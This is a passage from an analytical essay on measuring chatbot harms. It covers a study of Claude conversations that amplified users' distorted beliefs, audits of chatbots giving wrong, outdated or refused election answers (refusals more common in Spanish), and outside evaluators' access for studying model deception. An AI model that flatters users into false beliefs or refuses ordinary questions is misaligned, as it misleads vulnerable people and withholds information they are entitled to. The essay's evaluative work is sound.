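| Severe vulnerability | About 0.3% | 1 in 300 |

At 100 million conversations a day, the number Sharma and colleagues use as an illustration, 76,000 would have severe potential for reality distortion, and 48,000 would involve actualized reality distortion. The 48,000 include conversations with only moderate potential, so they are not a subset of the 76,000.

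Averages are misleading here too. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three kinds of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of the total. A company could therefore lower its overall rate by signing up more programmers, even if the rate for each topic stayed the same.

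Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actualized distortion are probably too low, because someone who acts on bad advice may never return to the chatbot to say so. This is plausible, but false alarms could also inflate the figures. A rate of 0.048% is about 720 of the 1.5 million conversations. If the classifier wrongly flagged one conversation in 5,000, 300 of those 720 would be mistakes. The researchers found that more than 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe), so a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe".

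The classifier also had no reference belief in many cases. The most common subject of potential distortion was what somebody else was thinking or feeling. If Claude agrees that a user's partner is a narcissist, nobody can tell from the transcript whether this is false. The study can show that Claude was more certain than the evidence justified, but it often can't show that the user ended up with a false belief, which is a good reason to call the distortion "potential".

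All four amplifying factors were associated with higher rates of both potential and actualized distortion. Authority projection and attachment had the strongest associations with whether potential distortion became actual. These results fit the view that both sides contribute, as does the finding that users most often actively sought the distortion and built on it, while Claude most often contributed by agreeing with them. But the same classifier rated both sides from the same transcript, and a remark like "I trust you more than my doctor" might raise several ratings at once. The associations also don't show that vulnerability caused the distortion, since a user who arrives with a delusion may already be in crisis. Nor do they excuse the developer, because Claude should be especially careful not to mislead someone in an acute crisis.

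User ratings would not have revealed the problem. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than usual. Such potential also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, but the users who send in ratings may have changed.

A study like this can find things that no recruited volunteer would produce, such as a persecution story that grows over 50 exchanges. It can't replace an experiment, because users choose what to talk about and nobody asks them what they believed beforehand.

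### An audit of answers alone

Many audits look only at a chatbot's answers. One of the largest concerned the US midterm elections of November 2026. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI chatbots and search tools, using the exact wording of popular Google searches. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were outdated or wrong about a stated fact. Claude was wrong or outdated in one answer in three, Copilot in one in four, and ChatGPT in one in ten.

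The testers also judged that 5.9% of the answers could mislead a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step. This is a better measure of danger than the 13.9%, but it is still a judgment about imaginary voters. If 1,000 people ask, 59 may get such an answer, but some of them will already know the date, check it or have no plan to vote. The test can't show whether 5 or 50 of the 59 would be misled, or whether those misled would mostly be first-time voters. It also leaves out the rest of the conversation, in which a voter might ask, "Are you sure?" and get a correction or a more confident mistake.

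Error rates are also a poor measure of how often people get no answer, since a chatbot that refused every question in Spanish would make no factual errors in Spanish. When the testers asked the same voting questions in both languages, 32% of the Spanish ones produced a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the English ones.

An audit's results also depend on what it counts as an error. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports another test, in which nearly a third of answers about voting were incomplete or outdated. That figure includes incomplete answers, so it doesn't show that the chatbots improved between September and October.

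The testers and the companies disagreed about what the October test had measured. According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026), Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, which lets programmers send questions to a model directly. The nonprofit replied that it got comparable results on the website. Meta had made a similar objection to an earlier election test, described in Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* A spokesperson called the analysis "meaningless" because the public wouldn't use the developer version of Meta's model. Proof News answered that voters may well unknowingly encounter such versions through apps that other companies build on them.

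A company's website may add instructions, web search or warnings, so testing the developer interface can't establish how the website behaves. But the interface is also a product, and its users are listeners too. An auditor should test whichever version a given group uses and report each version separately, as she would with different models.

### What outside evaluators can see

An auditor can recruit listeners on her own, but she can't see a model's training or its users' conversations unless the developer lets her. In late 2026, two leading developers gave outside evaluators more access than before.

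Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Сизов's Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), gives more of the terms. The six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can remove information in certain categories, including customer data. METR can then say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

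A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would examine its systems: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's agreement bears most directly on deception. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks from early December 2026 studying how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. They can read a few models' raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers) and many transcripts from training and testing. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove non-public information from the report, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

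Transluce itself says this is not comparable to employee-level access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but points out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access in September.

This access should help mainly with the speaker's side. If a model writes in its chain of thought that a customer won't notice an omission, that is much better evidence of an aim to deceive than anything in the reply. But neither company has announced that evaluators may read users' conversations. Anthropic's right to remove customer data suggests that METR could come across some, but that doesn't amount to permission to study it. The terms that Transluce lists cover transcripts from training and testing, which may have no human listener.

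Companies have good reasons not to hand over private conversations, but evaluators don't have to read them. An evaluator could write the instructions for a classifier like the one in Sharma and colleagues' study, have the company run it on its own computers, and receive only the totals for each group of users. To check the classifier, the evaluator could ask some users to donate their conversations and answer questions about what they believed before and after the conversations. OpenAI would have to approve such a request from Transluce, but Transluce has said it will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined.
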